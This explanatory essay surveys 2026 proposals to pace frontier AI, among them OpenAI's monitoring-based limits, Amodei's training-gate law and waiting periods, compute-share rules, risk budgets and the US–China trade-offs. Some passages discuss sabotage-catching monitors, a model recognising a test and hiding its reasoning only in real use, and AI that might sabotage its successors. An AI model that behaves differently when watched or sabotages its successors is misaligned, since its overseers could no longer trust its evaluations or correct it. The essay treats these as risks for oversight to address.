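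The other post, by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is broader. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, because even a perfectly aligned AI could become so hard to understand that people couldn't control it. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. For the first limit, it would mainly have to show that people can monitor the model. OpenAI cites its September pause as a reason for common rules, since it made a real sacrifice by stopping and didn't know whether other companies followed comparable standards.

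Neither post gives a score for the first limit. Suppose it were 0.72, just short of the range from 0.70 to 0.68 in which Pachocki expects new abilities. OpenAI, at about 0.76, would soon have to wait, while Microsoft, whose MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, could keep improving until it reached the limit too. A fixed limit therefore restricts the leaders most, which gives them a reason to hesitate over an agreement that companies behind them have a reason to sign.

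The milestone is just as vague. A usable version might require a monitor to catch at least 99% of the sabotage attempts in a test designed by outsiders. To show this with 95% confidence, the monitor would need to catch about 300 varied attempts with no misses. Even then, the result would mean little if the model recognised the test and hid its reasoning only in real use.

The Greek technology site InfoCom notes that OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had found similar gaps in the legislative framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Its *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the framework as most detailed on matters such as preemption, which would stop states from making their own AI rules, and much less specific about how to measure models, where to set thresholds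 and who would do the assessments.

### A law that could stop a training run

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies had to slow the growth of capability so that safety work could catch up. He proposed three steps: companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement that included China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

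The second step may break competition law, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei therefore wants an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* For the third step, he describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Amodei's proposals for legislation have become stricter. In June, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent tests and let the government block or delay the deployment of dangerous models. The rules would have covered models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending (Quartz, 2026). In November, Amodei proposed extending the government's power to block models to their training and internal use.

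He now wants a law with five parts, which Mynavi News describes:

- Developers would assess a model's risks when they start to train it, when staff start to use it and when they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its training, internal use or release.
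- Independent evaluators would get access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- Authorities could block the training or use of a model that reached a set level of capability without meeting the matching safety standards.

The last part is a gate on training that a regulator would control instead of the developer. The regulator can use it only if somebody tests the model during the run. Amodei's outline requires a risk assessment at the start of training and another when staff begin to use the model. In the earlier example of a 100-day run, those could fall on day 0 and day 100, so the law would also need a schedule for testing checkpoints.

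thezvi supports these parts of the plan but doubts that the assessments and tests would force a reluctant company to change anything. He can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy of its own.

### Waiting periods

Amodei compares the 60-to-90-day wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Gupta quotes him in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* as saying that the wait would keep the "AI automation loop" from accelerating out of control.

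How much a wait slows a developer depends on how useful the new model is for research. Suppose the newest model could complete the research for its successor in 120 days, and the previous model works half as fast. Under a 90-day wait, the previous model does 45 days' worth of the work, and the newest one then needs 75 days for the rest. The successor takes 165 days instead of 120, or 38% longer. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would add only seven days.

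The rule slows development most when AI is speeding it up most. Suppose the newest model needs just 30 days to do a piece of research. The previous model can finish the same work in 60 days, before the wait ends, so the research takes twice as long as it would have without the rule.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, suggests a much longer wait of about nine months. It published its ideas the week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a limit, but did not set one.

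According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, another advantage of the nine-month rule is that the public would probably get to use models before companies used them in AI research. Enforcing the rule would take auditors who can tell AI research from other work. Anthropic exempts safety and security research from its own 14-day wait, but the AI Futures Project warns that exemptions could be easy to game.

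### Limits on computing

The AI Futures Project also suggests controlling what companies do with their chips. The simplest rule would make them use all their computing power to serve customers, which would stop frontier training. A more lasting version would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

A company that had used 40% of its computing for capability research would have to cut that share to 5%. The effective cut would be smaller, because some safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that this effect is equivalent to using another 5% of the company's computing for capability research.

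Auditors inside the companies would check the shares, but they may struggle to tell safety research from capability research. So companies would have to publish the results of their safety work and nearly all of its code. Rivals could then copy the research of any company that used its safety share to build a better model. Companies would also have to stop buying AI-generated data and training on customers' data, because otherwise a friendly customer could do capability research for them.

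In 2025, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed hard caps of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. The second cap would also apply to finished models. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites Aguirre's ideas for enforcement through the chips themselves, such as chips that report their location, meter their use or prove what training they have done.

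### Limits on speed and risk

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note its author calls rough, describes a pause rule for AI that speeds up AI research. The rule treats such AI as very dangerous once it makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. If the training compute a company needed to reach a given ability used to halve every year, it would now halve every four months, falling to an eighth after a year.

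One warning would come if a company made three years' worth of progress in 18 months and AI was a plausible cause. If AI was very likely the cause, six months at that pace would be enough. The company would also test whether a model could do a set of research tasks alone, to catch a more sudden change. After either warning, it would have to pause unless it had security against state hackers, protection against AI that might sabotage its successors, and outside approval for its most important decisions.

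Forethought's warning level is stricter than Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which covers overall progress rather than software alone. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, Forethought's warning level of double speed corresponds to 1.5 times the normal overall rate in Anthropic's example. Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal overall rate corresponds to triple algorithmic speed, which is Forethought's danger level.

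METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9. If all of it came from software, Anthropic's software progress was about 2.8 times the normal speed, well above Forethought's warning level and close to its danger level. The comparison is rough, because the baselines differ and some of the acceleration may have come from extra computing power.

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule limits risk directly. Several outside groups would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would combine their estimates. In the AI Futures Project's example, each company must stay below 1% a month. Per hour, that is about 14,000 times the limit the group says American regulators set for a catastrophic aircraft failure, and the possible harm is far worse. The group acknowledges that the figure is enormously high but thinks even this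 might be hard to achieve.

A monthly limit on risk also allows the total risk to grow over time. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months create a combined risk of about 42% (1 − 0.99^54). If the limit slows them down so that the dangerous period lasts 30 months, and they still run the full 1% every month, the combined risk rises to about 60%. A regulator would therefore need to cap the total risk as well.

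| Proposal | What lifts the limit | Who checks or enforces it | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shared limit | A milestone in monitoring | Not stated | The first score, the milestone and the enforcer |
| Amodei's capability standards | Meeting the matching safety standard | Government agencies or licensed testers | The capability levels and the standards |
| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it | A government agency | How large an advance triggers the wait |
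| AI Futures Project's computing shares | Government changes them as it measures capability | Auditors inside companies | Which results would change the shares |
| AI Futures Project's risk budget | Lower estimated risk | Outside assessors and the government | A reliable way to estimate the risk |
| Aguirre's caps | A decision to raise them | Governments, partly through the chips | What evidence would justify raising them |
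| Forethought's pause rule | Protective measures | The company, with outside approval of major decisions | How good the measures have to be |

State lawmakers have asked for an agreement with even fewer details. In September, Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California called on companies to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, according to the California State Senate. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they ask for cooperation to last until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. Applying this condition would require a way to compare progress on safety with progress on capability, and nobody has one.

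### Will rivals join?

Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported Amodei's first essay, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, citing Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Companies held back several models that year without any agreement, which supports his view, but most of those delays were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

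President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He also argues that strict rules could let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This objection is serious because, if AI determines which country is strongest, slowing down could give an authoritarian government a lasting advantage. Carlsmith favours restraint but thinks the AI safety debate has been too unwilling to admit this trade-off.

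He replies that a country does not always gain by continuing to race. In his example, a country that rushes alone to superintelligence faces a 50% chance of human extinction. The chance is 60% if its rival gets there first and 10% if both go slowly. To complete the example, suppose the country values a world it leads at 100, a shared world at 75, a world its rival leads at 50 and extinction at 0.

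If the rival goes slowly, rushing is worth 50 (50% of 100) and going slowly is worth 67.5 (90% of 75), so both countries are better off going slowly. If the rival rushes, going slowly is worth only 20 (40% of 50), and the country will probably rush too. Each country therefore needs good reason to believe the other will go slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

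The result depends on what leaders believe. A president who thinks rushing carries only a 20% risk of extinction would value rushing at 80 and would rush even if China waited. An agreement therefore depends partly on persuading governments that the danger is real.

The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could slow down for a while even if China did not. It estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. Amodei wants to protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) names three bills he supports.

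These controls could make it harder to reach an agreement with China later. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's first essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Each side would also need to check that the other was complying. The New Indian Express compares this with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. A data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

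Carlsmith sees another problem with letting development resume. A developer that wants to pass a limit may have to reveal its methods to show that the next model is safe. An American regulator could keep those methods secret from competing companies, but an international body with Chinese staff could hardly convince the US government that it would keep them from the Chinese government.

### Would progress move elsewhere?

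Developers under a limit will look for improvements it doesn't cover. A cap on log-perplexity still allows gains from RL training, as the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 shows, and a cap on computing power still allows gains from better algorithms.

Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. These times may be too short, because a pause would probably slow research on algorithms, but they could be too long if AI does more of the research.

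Regulators could lower the cap to compensate. After two years, training with Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would produce as much capability as 8 × 10^27 FLOP does now, so regulators would have to cut the cap to about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP to hold capability steady. But many more organisations can afford a training run of that size, so inspectors would have more organisations to watch. Carlsmith thinks an international limit on computing could work for at least a few years, but he is much less confident about decades.

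A combination of limits would be harder to get around. For example, an agreement could limit pretraining by log-perplexity and later training by tests of particular abilities. Such an agreement would still miss abilities that nobody thought to test for.

### Would held-back progress arrive at once?

Barnett's objection to a long freeze applies to these limits too, because developers could use all the accumulated gains in chips and algorithms as soon as a limit ends. If effective compute would have grown 15-fold over a year, a developer that waited out the year could make most of that jump in one training run, passing through nearly two of Anthropic's old fourfold testing intervals. At the same rate, a six-week wait would accumulate only about 1.4-fold growth.

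Carlsmith prefers rules that keep applying at each new capability level, much like a scaling policy, over a single pause. OpenAI's successive limits would work this way if each one were close to the last. The agreement should therefore set the second limit, or at least the largest permitted step, before anyone passes the first.

Successive limits cannot help if the agreement collapses. The AI Futures Project has proposed that countries in an international deal be able to destroy one another's computing hardware if the deal collapses, so that none can race ahead with the chips it has built up. This might deter cheating, but it could also start a conflict.

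### Who would hold the power?

Some critics worry that the largest companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) replies in Fortune that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Anthropic's June proposal would have spared smaller developers the cost of compliance, but large ones could still influence the standards.

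Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has the opposite worry, that companies would end up policing themselves. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, a power METR does not have over Anthropic.

A government with that power could abuse it. The AI Futures Project warns that officials could punish a company they disliked by influencing its risk assessment, and the company would struggle to prove bias. A rule on computing shares would be harder to misuse, because auditors can check the figures and every company has the same limit, but it would track danger less closely than a rule based on assessed risk.

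Carlsmith is fairly relaxed about a national regulator, since the American aviation authority certifies aircraft without building any. He worries more about international enforcement. To be sure that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, governments would need surveillance he describes as extremely scary. He is especially concerned about plans for one country to impose the limits on everyone else by military force, even if that country is a democracy.

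### What would delay cost?

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so more people could die if it is delayed. Carlsmith considers an extreme case in which safe superintelligence would end all ordinary deaths. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If only people alive today count, another year of delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the aim is for humanity to survive, he compares that reduction with the risk from other existential dangers such as engineered pandemics, which he puts at roughly 0.1% a year.

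Suppose the risk from AI is 20%, and three successive years of safety work would reduce it to 15%, 13% and 12.5%. The first two years of delay are worthwhile even if we consider only people alive today. The third cuts the risk by only half a percentage point, which is enough to justify the delay only if we also consider future generations. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and expects at least a few years of delay to be worthwhile.

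Some lawmakers want to go further. Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI in September, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. A permanent ban is simpler than the other proposals because it needs no test for moving past the limit. But on Carlsmith's reasoning it goes too far, because the losses from waiting would continue after further delay had stopped making AI much safer.
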